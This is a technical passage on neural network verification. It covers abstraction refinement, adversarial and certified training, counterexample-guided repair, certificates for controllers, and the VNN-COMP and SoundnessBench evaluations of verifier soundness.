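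Cohen and colleagues keep the merging method but change the property. Let l′ be a lower bound on the merged network's output and u an upper bound on the original's. Merging therefore raises the output by at least d = l′ − u at every input. If d is positive, the verifier can check "y′ ≤ c + d" instead of "y′ ≤ c". In their example, d = 1,400 − 714 = 686, so the limit rises from 800 to 1,486. The merged output is at most 1,470, so the proof succeeds in the first round.

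However, u = 714 already proves "y ≤ 800" without any abstraction, and u is likewise sufficient whenever a raised limit leads to a proof. The merged output is at least l′ everywhere, so it can stay within the raised limit only if l′ ≤ c + l′ − u, which means u ≤ c. With this formula for d, raising the limit can therefore save rounds of refinement only when computing bounds on the original network would already have proved the property. A lower bound on y′(x) − y(x), computed for both networks at the same x, would not have this limitation.

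Star sets are another kind of abstraction, which simplifies the set of values passing through the network and leaves the nodes in place. A star set consists of a centre, a list of directions, and linear constraints on the distance moved along each direction. For the tent's second node, with value h, a verifier can keep the constraints h ≥ 0, h ≥ x − 0.5 and h ≤ x/2. The output x − 2h is then at most 0.5, which immediately proves "y ≤ 0.6". The earlier abstraction, which deleted the node, kept only h ≥ 0. If a star set is too coarse, the verifier can refine it by splitting it at a node into an active and an inactive part. Antal, Link and Ábrahám developed a CEGAR method for star sets. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) cites this method and uses counterexamples to guide the splits in branch and bound.

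### Why the answers are correct and the loop ends

The loop returns "holds" only if a sound verifier has proved y′(x) ≤ c for every allowed x. Since y(x) ≤ y′(x), the property then holds for the real network too. The loop returns "violated" only after running the real network on the counterexample and confirming the violation. Both answers are therefore correct, even if the tool chooses poorly which nodes to merge or restore.

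The guarantee depends on the abstraction being valid. A bug in the merging code can cause a false "holds" if it produces a network whose output is sometimes lower than the original's. A failed attack cannot cause this error. A proof that other software can check would guard against such bugs. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) develops a framework for producing these proofs, using abstractions from CORA, a verification toolbox for MATLAB.

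The refinement loop terminates if the verifier always finishes with "holds" or "violated". The tool performs a finite number k of merging, freezing or cutting steps at the start and none later. Each refinement reverses at least one of these steps, so after at most k refinements the abstract network computes the same function as the original. A counterexample to that network cannot be spurious, so the loop ends with the verifier's answer. With an incomplete verifier, the loop may have to return "unknown".

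Neither argument requires each refined network to be closer to the original than the last. That condition, y ≤ y″ ≤ y′ for a refined output y″, is still useful because it prevents later refinements from bringing back a spurious counterexample that an earlier one excluded.

### Why termination says little about time

An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden nodes, which may become 1,200 when Elboher and colleagues' method prepares the network for merging. Merging as much as possible leaves at most 24 nodes across the six hidden layers, so there can be 1,176 mergers to undo. If each refinement undoes one merger, the verifier may run 1,177 times. The last run would be on a network that computes the same function as the original but has four times as many hidden nodes.

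The time added by failed rounds depends on how quickly verification time grows with network size. If verification time doubles with each restored node, all the failed rounds together take less time than the last round. If it grows in proportion to the number of nodes, restoring n nodes one at a time takes roughly n/2 times as long as the final round. Restoring them in batches that each double the network's size would keep the total time below twice that of the final round.

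In some tools, refinement undoes most of the abstraction. Liu and colleagues ran Elboher and colleagues' tool on robustness properties of the ACAS Xu networks, with four limits on the size of the perturbation. On the queries it solved, the final abstract networks averaged 684 to 887 hidden nodes, depending on the limit and the merging strategy, compared with 300 in the original networks. The final networks from Liu and colleagues' own tool averaged 210 to 271.

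The amount of refinement needed also depends on whether the property is true. Ostrovsky and colleagues tested their method on three networks that recognise handwritten digits. When the property was true, the tool usually proved it on a small abstract network after few refinements. When the property was false, the tool often had to restore the whole network, and they concluded that gradual refinement was ineffective. The loop can stop once an abstraction is precise enough to prove a true property, and a coarse one may be enough. No abstraction can prove a false property, so the loop has to continue until the verifier happens to return a real counterexample.

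### Counterexamples from attacks and from failed proofs

The attack-first pipeline searches for a counterexample on the real network, and verification ends if an attack succeeds. In CEGAR, the counterexample comes from a failed proof about an abstraction of the network, so it may be spurious. A spurious counterexample is mainly useful for showing where the abstraction is too coarse. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a method that first explores the subproblems that seem most likely to contain a counterexample, without changing the approximation.

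Adversarial attacks complement abstraction because they can quickly refute false properties, on which the CEGAR loop tends to be slow. Cohen and colleagues mention a version of CEGAR that runs attacks during verification to expose violations sooner. Ostrovsky and colleagues suggest trying to turn spurious counterexamples into real ones by correcting the values of the nodes that the abstraction cut off. An attack on the real network can also start from a spurious counterexample. For the property "y ≤ 0.4" on the tent, five gradient steps of 0.1 lead from the spurious counterexample x = 1 to the peak at x = 0.5, which is a real counterexample.

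## Theory: training and repairing a network on its counterexamples

A confirmed counterexample proves that the network violates the property, but the developers still need a network that satisfies it. They can use the counterexample to change the weights. Adversarial training does this during training, with inputs that an attack finds near each training example. Counterexample-guided repair starts with a trained network and alternates between finding violations and removing them.

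### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues write the aim of adversarial training as

minimise over θ: ρ(θ) = E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, t) ]

θ stands for all the weights and biases, x is an example with correct label t, and S is the set of allowed perturbations, such as every change of at most ε per pixel. The inner maximum is the loss on the worst allowed version of x. The expectation E averages this worst loss over the distribution of examples. Ordinary training minimises the same average without the inner maximum.

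A small ρ would guarantee something. With the cross-entropy loss, any value below ln 2 (about 0.69) means that the network gives the correct label a probability above one half and so classifies the input correctly. If ρ is 0.07, at most about 10% of examples can have a worst loss of 0.69 or more, so at least about 90% have no counterexample in S. But computing the inner maximum exactly is as hard as verifying the network, so adversarial training uses an attack instead:

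1. Take a small batch of training examples.
2. For each example, run an attack such as PGD from a random point in the allowed set, and keep the input it ends on.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at those inputs, treating the inputs as fixed.
4. Move the weights a small step against that gradient, and start again with the next batch.

Mądry and colleagues run the attack from a single random point each time training visits an example, because training visits each example many times and the attack starts from a new point on each visit.

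Danskin's theorem justifies step 3, even though the worst input depends on the weights and may move when they change. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights exists and varies continuously, and only one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then the gradient of the worst loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at x + δ*, with δ* held fixed. A small enough step against this gradient therefore lowers the worst loss.

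The tent network shows this if its first node gets an adjustable output weight a:

y(x) = a·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between 0 and 1.

The original network has a = 1. For any a between 0 and 2, the peak is at x = 0.5 and has height a/2, so the height rises by 0.5 per unit of a. At the fixed input x = 0.5, the output also rises by 0.5 per unit of a, as the theorem predicts.

### Where real networks break the theorem's assumptions

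The ReLU function is not differentiable at zero, so the loss of a ReLU network is not continuously differentiable. Mądry and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because the points where differentiability fails have measure zero and training should never land exactly on one.

A more important problem is that PGD may stop at a local maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) says that the theorem therefore does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues argue that one can restrict S to a region where no point has a higher loss than the local maximum. The step then lowers the worst loss in that region, but the worst loss over all of S may still rise.

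A poor attack can stop training altogether, as *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) illustrates with a one-dimensional example. This can also happen on the tent. Suppose the loss is y and PGD starts at x = 0. The computed slope at that crease is zero, so the attack doesn't move. The output at x = 0 is zero for every a, so the gradient with respect to a is also zero, and training doesn't move the peak.

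A different problem arises when several inputs tie for the worst loss. Mądry and colleagues concluded from the theorem that the gradient at any worst input, if nonzero, gives a direction that lowers the worst loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed with a counterexample that a step in this direction can raise the worst loss at any learning rate.

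Even in a linear model, a gradient step on one worst-case input can raise the worst loss. Let the output be u + v·x for x between −2 and 1, let the loss equal the output, and start at u = v = 0. Every input then has loss 0, so they all tie for worst. If the attack returns x = 1, the gradient with respect to (u, v) is (1, 1), and a step of size s leads to u = v = −s. The loss at x = 1 falls to −2s, but the loss at x = −2 rises to s, so the worst loss increases for any s > 0. Lowering u alone would have reduced the loss at every input.

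*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) traces the flaw to relying on a single adversarial example and describes a remedy that combines the gradients from several. In the linear model, the gradient is (1, 1) at x = 1 and (1, −2) at x = −2. Adding two thirds of the first to one third of the second gives (1, 0), so the step lowers only u. Latorre and colleagues developed a training method from the corrected reading of the theorem. Ordinary PGD training still did better on one common type of network, which they say current theory cannot explain.

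Solving the attacker's and trainer's problems exactly might not help either. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) study a version in which the attacker and the trainer take turns, each choosing the best response to the other's last move. They prove that this process may never settle, even for a linear classifier and when a robust solution exists.

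### Lower and upper bounds on the worst loss

An attack evaluates the loss at one allowed input, so the loss it finds cannot exceed the worst-case loss. Adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A low training loss means that this attack found no high-loss inputs near the training examples, but the worst-case loss could still be high.

Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss around each training example. For each wrong label, bound propagation computes a lower bound on the correct label's score minus the wrong label's score. Cross-entropy falls as these differences grow, so computing it from the lower bounds gives a value at least as large as the true worst-case loss. If all the lower bounds are positive, the network provably has no counterexample around that training example. The proof does not cover new images, so researchers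 run a verifier on each test image and report the share it certifies.

The two bounds can be far apart. For the three-node network from the discussion of attacks, y(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 8·ReLU(x − 0.9), with y as the loss, an attack that starts below 0.9 reports about 0.5. The true maximum is 0.8, and plain interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1 + 0 + 0.8 = 1.8. If the property is "y ≤ 0.6", the attack misses a real violation of 0.2, and the interval bound overstates that violation as 1.2.

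Because the upper bound is loose, certified training can restrict a network too much, as the two-node tent shows. The tent satisfies "y ≤ 0.6" for every a up to 1.2. Interval arithmetic bounds the output by a, so certified training would push a down to 0.6, and the peak would fall to 0.3. The resulting network is easy to verify but much flatter than the property requires. In image classifiers, the corresponding effect is lower accuracy on unperturbed images.

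Plain interval arithmetic has worked best in training, although its bounds are the loosest and tighter ones might be expected to sacrifice less accuracy. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the relative smoothness and continuity of the loosest bounds. Adversarially trained networks keep more of their accuracy, but verifiers usually cannot certify them in reasonable time, so nobody can tell how many of the inputs on which they appear robust actually have no counterexample.

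Newer methods therefore mix the two losses. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

α · (upper bound) + (1 − α) · (attack loss)

where α between 0 and 1 sets the balance. In the three-node example, α = 0.1 gives 0.1 × 1.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.63, which is below the true maximum of 0.8. The mixture is thus no longer a bound of either kind. SABR, another method, uses PGD to choose the centre of a smaller box inside the allowed set and applies interval arithmetic only there, so a worse input outside the small box can escape it.

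*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls this kind of interpolation "unsound but favourable". The unsound loss doesn't invalidate the final certificate, because a sound verifier checks the network after training. Every method's settings trade accuracy on unperturbed images against the share of images certified. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue that researchers should compare methods over the whole range of trade-offs, since a comparison at one setting can favour either method.

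### Repair with a verifier in the loop

Adversarial training lowers an average, so it can accept a violation on one example in exchange for improvements on others. Repair treats the property as a constraint. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, state the problem as

minimise J(θ), subject to F(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every allowed x

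where F is nonnegative exactly when the network satisfies the property at x. J measures what the developers want to preserve, for example through the training loss or the distance from the original weights. A continuous set of inputs gives infinitely many constraints, so the loop handles a few at a time:

1. Find weights that minimise J subject to the constraints for the counterexamples found so far. At the start there are none.
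2. Run a verifier on the new network. If the property holds, stop.
3. Otherwise, add the verifier's counterexample to the list and return to step 1.

Suppose the property is "y ≤ 0.4", the loop may change only the tent's weight a, and J is the distance |a − 1|. The verifier might first return x = 0.45, where y = 0.45. The smallest change that removes this violation sets a to 0.4/0.45, or about 0.889. The peak at x = 0.5 is then about 0.444, so the network still violates the property. If the verifier had returned the worst input, x = 0.5, the repair would have set a to 0.8. This would have lowered the peak to exactly 0.4, and the property would have held everywhere.

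When the loop ends, the network satisfies the property, provided that the verifier is sound. It is also an optimal repair. The last step 1 minimised J subject to only some of the constraints, and any weights that satisfy all of them also satisfy those few, so they can't do better. (If step 1 finds only a local minimum of J, the repair is locally optimal.)

### When the repair loop is certain to end

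Boetius and colleagues analyse when the loop is guaranteed to stop after a finite number of rounds. In the table, a convex polytope is a region with flat sides and no dents, such as a box, and the worst counterexample is the one with the lowest F.

| Model | Allowed inputs | Counterexample returned | Must the loop end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models, including linear regression and networks without activation functions | Closed convex polytope | Worst | Yes |
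| A single ReLU or sigmoid neuron, including linear classifiers | Box | Worst, at a corner if several tie | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded set | Worst | Unknown |
| Neural network | Unbounded set | Worst | No |
| Any model, even linear regression | Even a bounded interval | Any | No |

The two positive results assume that the property is linear in the outputs, as "y ≤ 0.4" is. A linear function on a polytope has its minimum at a corner. So does the output of a single neuron on a box, because it only rises or only falls as each input increases. A polytope has finitely many corners, so the verifier eventually returns one for the second time unless the loop ends first. The weights then satisfy the constraint at that corner, and since it is the worst point, they satisfy the property everywhere. For a model with one input, Boetius and colleagues skip the loop and impose the constraint at both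 ends of the interval.

The paper's simplest example with unbounded inputs has one adjustable number θ. The property is ReLU(θ − x) + ReLU(−θ) ≥ 1 for every real x, and the objective J = ReLU(−θ) penalises negative values of θ. Setting θ = −1 satisfies the property for every x. But the loop can start at θ = 0, where x = 0 is a worst counterexample. Raising θ to at least 1 removes this counterexample and keeps J at its minimum of 0. If the loop chooses θ = 1, then x = 1 is a new counterexample. The loop can continue like this forever, moving further from the solution in every round.

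The open case is the one that matters most in practice, since local robustness and the ACAS Xu properties both have bounded inputs. The proof for linear models fails here because the worst input can lie anywhere in the set, and it can move when the weights change. The tent shows what such movement can do. Fix a = 1 and let the loop adjust the position b of the crease instead:

y(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − b)

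The peak is now at x = b and has height b, so "y ≤ 0.4" requires b ≤ 0.4. When b = 0.5, the worst input is x = 0.5, and the smallest change that repairs it is b = 0.45. But this moves the peak to x = 0.45, where the network still violates the property. The next repairs are b = 0.425 and b = 0.4125. Each round halves the remaining error, so b never reaches 0.4, even though the verifier always returns the worst input. Boetius and colleagues leave open the case in which the loop may change all the weights together, and this example does not settle that case because it has only one adjustable bias.

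Most verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find, and repair with such a verifier can continue forever. This can happen even for a model with output θ − x, inputs from 0 to 1 and the property "output ≥ 0". With J = |θ|, the right answer is θ = 1, and a verifier that returned the worst input, x = 1, would lead there in one step. If the verifier instead returns 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10 and so on, always staying below 1/2, the repaired θ never reaches 1/2. On the tent with adjustable a, the counterexamples 0.45, 0.475 and 0.4875 lead to a ≈ 0.889, 0.842 and 0.821, and the sequence can continue towards 0.8 without end. In experiments by Boetius and colleagues, repair usually succeeded with such verifiers anyway.

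### Making the loop stop

Termination theorems exist for similar loops that correct programs in program synthesis, but they cover only finite sets of inputs. The loop never repeats an input, so it eventually runs out of them. A computer can represent only finitely many numbers, but five 32-bit inputs have up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, about 10⁴⁸, so this gives no useful limit on the number of iterations.

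Requiring a margin gives a better guarantee that the loop ends. Suppose each repair must achieve F ≥ m at the known counterexamples, for some m > 0, and the weights stay within limits that keep the slope of F with respect to x below K. A new counterexample has F < 0, so it must lie at least m/K away from every earlier one. A bounded set can contain only finitely many points that far apart, so the loop ends if every repair succeeds, whichever counterexamples the verifier returns. With m = 0.01, the crease in the last example moves to 0.445, 0.4175, 0.404 and then 0.397, where the network satisfies the property.

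The general limit is much higher than four rounds. In the crease example, K is about 1, so the limit is around 100 counterexamples. With five inputs and the same spacing, it is around 10 billion. The margin also makes the result slightly suboptimal, since the loop moved the crease to 0.397 when 0.4 would have been enough.

SpecRepair, a repair tool that Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021) present in *SpecRepair*, stops after a fixed number of repair steps. It always ends, but it may end without a verified network. It first searches for counterexamples with a fast optimiser and calls the verifier only when that search finds nothing. To remove counterexamples, it resumes training with a penalty added to the loss:

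training loss + Σ μᵢ · max(0, −F(θ, xᵢ))

Each weight μᵢ sets how strongly a violation at the counterexample xᵢ counts. If μᵢ is too small, the violation can remain. On the tent, with training loss (a − 1)² and the counterexample x = 0.5, a penalty weight of 0.4 gives a = 0.9 and a peak of 0.45. Any weight of 0.8 or more gives a = 0.8. SpecRepair updates the penalty weights during training.

### Training a controller together with a certificate

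A controller acts repeatedly, so a property such as "the spacecraft never exceeds a speed limit" must hold in every state the spacecraft passes through. A verifier could check this by chaining one copy of the network for each time step, but the problem soon becomes too large. A certificate, which is a function V that assigns a number to every state of the system, reduces the problem to a question about single steps.

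A *Lyapunov function* works like a measure of energy. It is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls with every step, so the system settles at the target. A *barrier function* separates safe from unsafe states. Its value is above a threshold in every unsafe state and below that threshold at the start, and no step takes the value across the threshold.

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, combine both in a certificate for reaching a goal while avoiding danger. It needs numbers α > β and ε > 0 such that

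- V ≤ β at every starting state,
- V ≥ α at every unsafe state, and
- from any state outside the goal with V ≤ β, the next step lowers V by at least ε.

If V also has a lower bound, every run from a starting state reaches the goal without passing through an unsafe state. V never rises above β during the run, so the run cannot enter an unsafe state, where V is at least α. Because of the lower bound, V cannot keep falling by ε forever, so the run must eventually reach the goal.

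For example, let the state x be a distance from 0 to 10. Runs start at x ≤ 4, the goal is x ≤ 1, states with x ≥ 8 are unsafe, and the controller reduces x by a fifth at every step. Then V(x) = x is a certificate with β = 4, α = 8 and ε = 0.2, because a fifth of any x above 1 is more than 0.2. It proves that every run reaches the goal within 15 steps, though the slowest run needs only 7.

For a neural controller, engineers usually train V as a second network, in a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS):

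1. Train V on sampled states, with a penalty wherever it breaks a condition. Some versions train the controller at the same time.
2. Ask a verifier for any state at which a condition fails. If there is none, stop.
3. Add that state, and often points near it, to the training data, and return to step 1.

Mandal and colleagues simplify step 1 by fixing V in advance on the goal and unsafe states, so the condition for unsafe states holds automatically. They also penalize sampled states that meet the conditions by less than a small margin, which leaves room for small errors between the samples.

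A counterexample in this loop refutes the certificate, but the controller may still be safe. Suppose the controller in the distance example moves from x = 3 to 3.1 and then straight to the goal. V(x) = x rises on the first step, so it fails as a certificate even though the run is safe. The loop might find a different V that works, or it might needlessly change the controller.

If the loop ends, V satisfies its conditions at every state the verifier covered, so the guarantee holds for the mathematical model of the system. It applies to the real vehicle only to the extent that the model is accurate. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) presents such a loop and says that it is not guaranteed to terminate in general.

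Some versions are guaranteed to terminate. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) gets this guarantee from a cutting-plane method, which tracks the set of certificates that the counterexamples have not yet excluded and tries one near its centre. Each failure removes a large part of the remaining set. With a single parameter between 0 and 1, the centre is the midpoint, and each counterexample removes at least half of the remaining range. If the valid values fill an interval of width 0.01, the loop finds one after at most six failures. The repairs of the tent took so long because each made the smallest possible change, and so stopped at the edge of what the known counterexamples allowed.

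If engineers stop the loop early, the last certificate still fails at a known state, and they have no proof that the controller is safe or unsafe. Mandal and colleagues point out that training V on more data instead of verifying it cannot give rigorous guarantees, because V may violate a condition at a state that nobody sampled.

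## Controlled tests and competitions of neural network verifiers

Theorems about verifiers apply to a program only if it implements its algorithm correctly. Researchers check this, and measure success rates and running times, by running different tools on the same problems or by creating problems whose answers they already know. The largest such comparison is VNN-COMP, whose regular track in 2026 had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. Each instance consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. Thirteen tools took part, on rented machines of equal cost.

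### What branch and bound adds to an attack

SuperSimple, the competition's baseline, never splits a problem into subproblems. It computes bounds with auto_LiRPA, a library that alpha-beta-CROWN also uses. Comparing the two tools therefore gives a rough idea of how much branch and bound contributes, although alpha-beta-CROWN also runs attacks inside the subproblems and ran on a graphics processor.

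Ladner and colleagues list results for SuperSimple and alpha-beta-CROWN on 16 benchmarks, nine of which are in the table. Across all 16, SuperSimple found 93% as many violations as alpha-beta-CROWN (1,007 against 1,087) but only 34% as many proofs (544 against 1,607).

| Benchmark | Violations: SuperSimple | Violations: alpha-beta-CROWN | Proofs: SuperSimple | Proofs: alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
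| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 662 | 662 | 161 | 418 |
| CORA (small image classifiers) | 126 | 127 | 21 | 25 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 33 | 33 | 0 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 35 | 38 | 0 | 139 |
| MalBeWare (malware classifiers) | 29 | 29 | 120 | 121 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 38 | 47 | 54 | 139 |
| SAT ReLU (logic puzzles) | 34 | 50 | 31 | 50 |
| ml4acopf (power grids) | 0 | 6 | 17 | 62 |
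| SoundnessBench (planted counterexamples) | 0 | 45 | 11 | 14 |

SuperSimple found 80 fewer violations than the winner, and 51 of those were in two benchmarks whose designers had made PGD fail. SoundnessBench contains deliberately hidden counterexamples. For ml4acopf, the designers adjusted the size of the allowed changes and the threshold for a violation until a simple PGD attack no longer succeeded. On the other 14 benchmarks, SuperSimple missed only 29 of 1,036 violations. A plain gradient attack is thus a good first step on most of these problems, but it is weakest on those that were selected using the same attack.

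One benchmark, SafeNLP, supplies about two thirds of SuperSimple's violations. Without it, the baseline's share of the winner's violations falls from 93% to 81%, while its share of the proofs hardly changes.

The running times also show why verifiers attack first. On six violated ACAS Xu instances near the start of the published list, alpha-beta-CROWN took 0.31 to 0.47 seconds, while its proofs for neighbouring instances took around two seconds. Bright, another branch-and-bound tool, took about a third of a second on five of the six violations and 48.9 seconds on the other. The difference would make sense if an early attack failed on that instance and branch and bound had to find the violation.

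### Sampling, gradients and search order

Vanderbilt University developed both NNV, which searches for counterexamples by sampling, and its Python successor, n2v, which also offers projected gradient descent (PGD). On CIFAR-100, where an input has 3,072 numbers, NNV found 12 violations and n2v found 32. On TinyImageNet, with 9,408 numbers, the counts were 10 and 35. But on ACAS Xu, where an input has only five numbers, NNV found all 47 violations and n2v found 38.

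This fits the theory, in which gradients help most when there are many inputs. The tools differ in other ways too, and NNV's exact analysis can also produce counterexamples on small networks. But NNV took seven to eight seconds on each of those six violations and about 19 seconds or more on nearby proofs, which suggests that sampling found the violations.

ACT, from the University of New South Wales, draws on research into choosing which subproblem to explore next, including the adaptive method that favours subproblems likely to contain a counterexample. It found 46 of the 47 ACAS Xu violations but only 14 of the 33 known violations in CIFAR-100. SuperSimple found all 33 without a search tree. A poor attack or slow bounds could explain ACT's CIFAR-100 result, so it does not show that the search order is at fault. Measuring the effect of search order would require running ACT twice and changing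 only the order.

Abstraction is even harder to assess from the competition. NNV and nnenum, which both use several levels of abstraction, proved 1,028 and 683 properties, while the winner proved 1,982. None of the 13 tool descriptions mentions merging a network's nodes and splitting them again when a counterexample is spurious, so the results provide no direct evidence about that form of CEGAR.

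### Rewriting a network without changing its outputs

The Relusplitter benchmark comes closer to a controlled experiment on how attacks and proofs differ. It uses a program that makes a network harder to verify without changing the function it computes. The program replaces nodes that never switch state on the allowed inputs with nodes that can.

One way to make a network harder to verify uses a simple identity. Suppose the input z to a ReLU node always lies between 1 and 3. The node is always active, so its output is z and a verifier needs no approximation. But z also equals 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z). If this expression replaces the original node, both new nodes can switch between active and inactive, and the verifier may have to split on them. An attack still gets the same outputs for the same inputs.

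The benchmark contains 120 instances, some original and some rewritten. SuperSimple, n2v, Bright and alpha-beta-CROWN each found all 24 known violations, but they differed widely in how many proofs they completed, with 28, 9, 58 and 96 respectively. The published totals combine the original and rewritten instances, so they do not measure how much the rewriting slowed each tool.

### Planting counterexamples that attacks miss

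When a tool reports that a property holds and no other tool can find a violation, the organisers have no way to check the answer. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) give an example from 2023 in *SoundnessBench*. The verifier Marabou reported proofs for every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no participant had found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

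Zhou and colleagues therefore built networks with known counterexamples. These had to be hard for attacks to find, because a verifier that finds one at the start returns "violated" without running its proof procedure. They generated random inputs of 10, 25 or 75 numbers with random labels, and allowed every number to change by up to ε, which was either 0.2 or 0.5. For half of the inputs, they chose a counterexample in advance, close to a corner of the allowed box, by moving every number up or down by 98% to 100% of ε.

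The training loss has two parts. The first teaches the network to give the planted point the wrong label. It has the form

max(0, s − s′ + 0.01)

where s is the score of the correct label and s′ that of the wrong one. This loss is zero once the wrong label leads by 0.01, so training has no reason to increase the lead. A larger lead made the counterexamples easier to find.

The second part is adversarial training on the rest of the box. Zhou and colleagues kept the attack points from the last 300 passes through the data and trained on all of them. Training on one new attack point at a time did not work, because each update undid earlier ones.

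They tested the two ideas separately in four settings, with five random seeds each. Without the cap on the lead, an average of at most 1.2 out of 10 counterexamples per network stayed hidden. With the cap, the averages were between 5.8 and 10. When they kept attack points from only the last pass or the last ten passes, no counterexamples stayed hidden.

After training, they attacked each network much harder, using PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps and a collection of attacks called AutoAttack. The final benchmark has 26 networks. All 260 planted points received the wrong label as intended. The attacks found a counterexample in 54 of the 260 boxes, and the planted points in the other 206 (79%) became the benchmark's hidden counterexamples.

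The 79% figure shows that five million gradient steps around one input can fail to find a counterexample that exists. It does not measure how often attacks miss counterexamples in ordinary networks, because these networks were trained to defeat attacks. In two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely, changing each number in the planted counterexample by less than a thousandth was enough, on average, to restore the correct label.

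Verifiers rarely found the hidden counterexamples either. Zhou and colleagues ran seven configurations of four verifiers, with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. On most architectures, most configurations found none. The highest rate was 65%, for alpha-beta-CROWN on networks with sigmoid activations. That rate is an average over two networks, one with a single hidden counterexample and the other with ten, so the verifier must have found the single one and three of the ten, or 4 out of 11.

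The benchmark also has 260 instances without planted counterexamples, which allow a comparison of splitting methods within the same verifier. On networks with ten inputs and four large hidden layers, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 75% of the instances by splitting the input box and 55% by splitting on nodes, while NeuralSAT proved 85% and 55%. On networks with one convolutional layer and 25 or 75 inputs, splitting on nodes did better in both tools (45% against 35% for alpha-beta-CROWN, and 47.5% against 35% for NeuralSAT). These results support the usual advice to split the input box only when there are few inputs.

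### The bugs that SoundnessBench exposed

Three verifiers returned "holds" for instances with hidden counterexamples. Two of them, alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT, did so on two convolutional networks with average pooling, which replaces each small window of values with its mean. The two networks had ten such instances between them. When splitting on nodes, both verifiers reported proofs for all ten. When splitting inputs, alpha-beta-CROWN reported proofs for seven and NeuralSAT for four.

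The cause was a bug in auto_LiRPA, which both tools used. The library computed bounds as if the pooling window always moved by its own width, so that neighbouring windows never overlapped. When a network used a different step, the bounds were wrong and the library gave no warning. The developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases.

This case shows a weakness in checking verifiers against each other. Two tools that share a library can agree on a wrong answer for the same reason. An attack on the network gives more independent evidence, but here the counterexamples were hidden from attacks.

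The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly reported that it had proved all ten false properties of a network with tanh activations and 19 of the 20 false properties of two vision transformers. Its developers suspect the connection to an external solver, Gurobi, but have not found the exact cause. The 2024 version made no false claims, though it does not support vision transformers. No verifier made a false claim about the plain ReLU networks without average pooling.

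Failing SoundnessBench is stronger evidence that a verifier is unsound than passing is that it is sound. Zhou and colleagues put deliberate bugs into alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see how large a bug had to be before the benchmark exposed it. In one test, the verifier randomly discarded some new subproblems at every step. On the four networks tested, it never falsely reported that a property held until it discarded about 38% to 45% of them. In another test, they shrank the computed bounds, and the first false answer appeared at a reduction of 26% to 50%.

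Time limits probably explain much of this. If every split creates two subproblems and the verifier discards 30% of them, an average of 1.4 remain, so the list of subproblems still grows unless the bounds settle enough of the others. A buggy verifier can therefore discard the subproblem that contains the counterexample and still run out of time before it answers "holds". Hard instances can hide errors this way, so a soundness test also needs instances that verifiers can finish.

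The 2025 competition included a version of SoundnessBench in which every property was false, and its public description said so. In 2026, the designers mixed true and false properties on two new networks. Five tools proved the same 14 properties. Alpha-beta-CROWN found 45 violations and Vibecheck found 39, while no other tool found more than 14. The top two results are far above the success rates in the original tests, but the networks differ, so part of the gain may come from counterexamples that were easier to find.

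### Logic puzzles with known answers

The correct answers in the SAT ReLU benchmark depend on whether logic formulas have solutions. Its designer generated 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of which have a solution, and turned each into a network with one hidden layer. Each formula has 2 to 100 variables and one to five times as many clauses as variables. The network's first output reaches 1 only when the inputs satisfy the formula, and its second output is positive if any input is neither 0 nor 1. A counterexample must have a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0, so one exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

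This construction resembles the one used to prove that verification is NP-hard, but alpha-beta-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright solved all 100 instances in 2026, with a time limit of about 100 seconds per instance. Random formulas with at most 100 variables can be far easier than the worst cases.

Some tools did far better at falsification than at proof on this benchmark. ACT, NNV and n2v each found all 50 violations, but ACT proved only one of the 50 true properties, and NNV and n2v proved none. SobolBox found 49 violations with a special search over inputs that are exactly 0 or 1. The inputs of a real counterexample must all be binary, so a tool that uses this fact has a much smaller space to search.

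All 14 of SuperSimple's penalised answers and CORA's only one came from this benchmark. The organisers do not yet use the known answers to score the tools, but they plan to consider doing so.

### The results of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, alpha-beta-CROWN led with 1,082 violations and 1,493 proofs, according to Kaulen and colleagues. In 2026 it found 1,182 violations and 1,982 proofs. The increase is weak evidence of progress, because the regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24. On the 16 that appear in both years, the tool found 1,093 violations and 1,522 proofs in 2026, only 11 and 29 more than in 2025. Some of those 16 also had different instances in 2026. The organisers have suggested adding benchmarks designed to measure progress from year to year.

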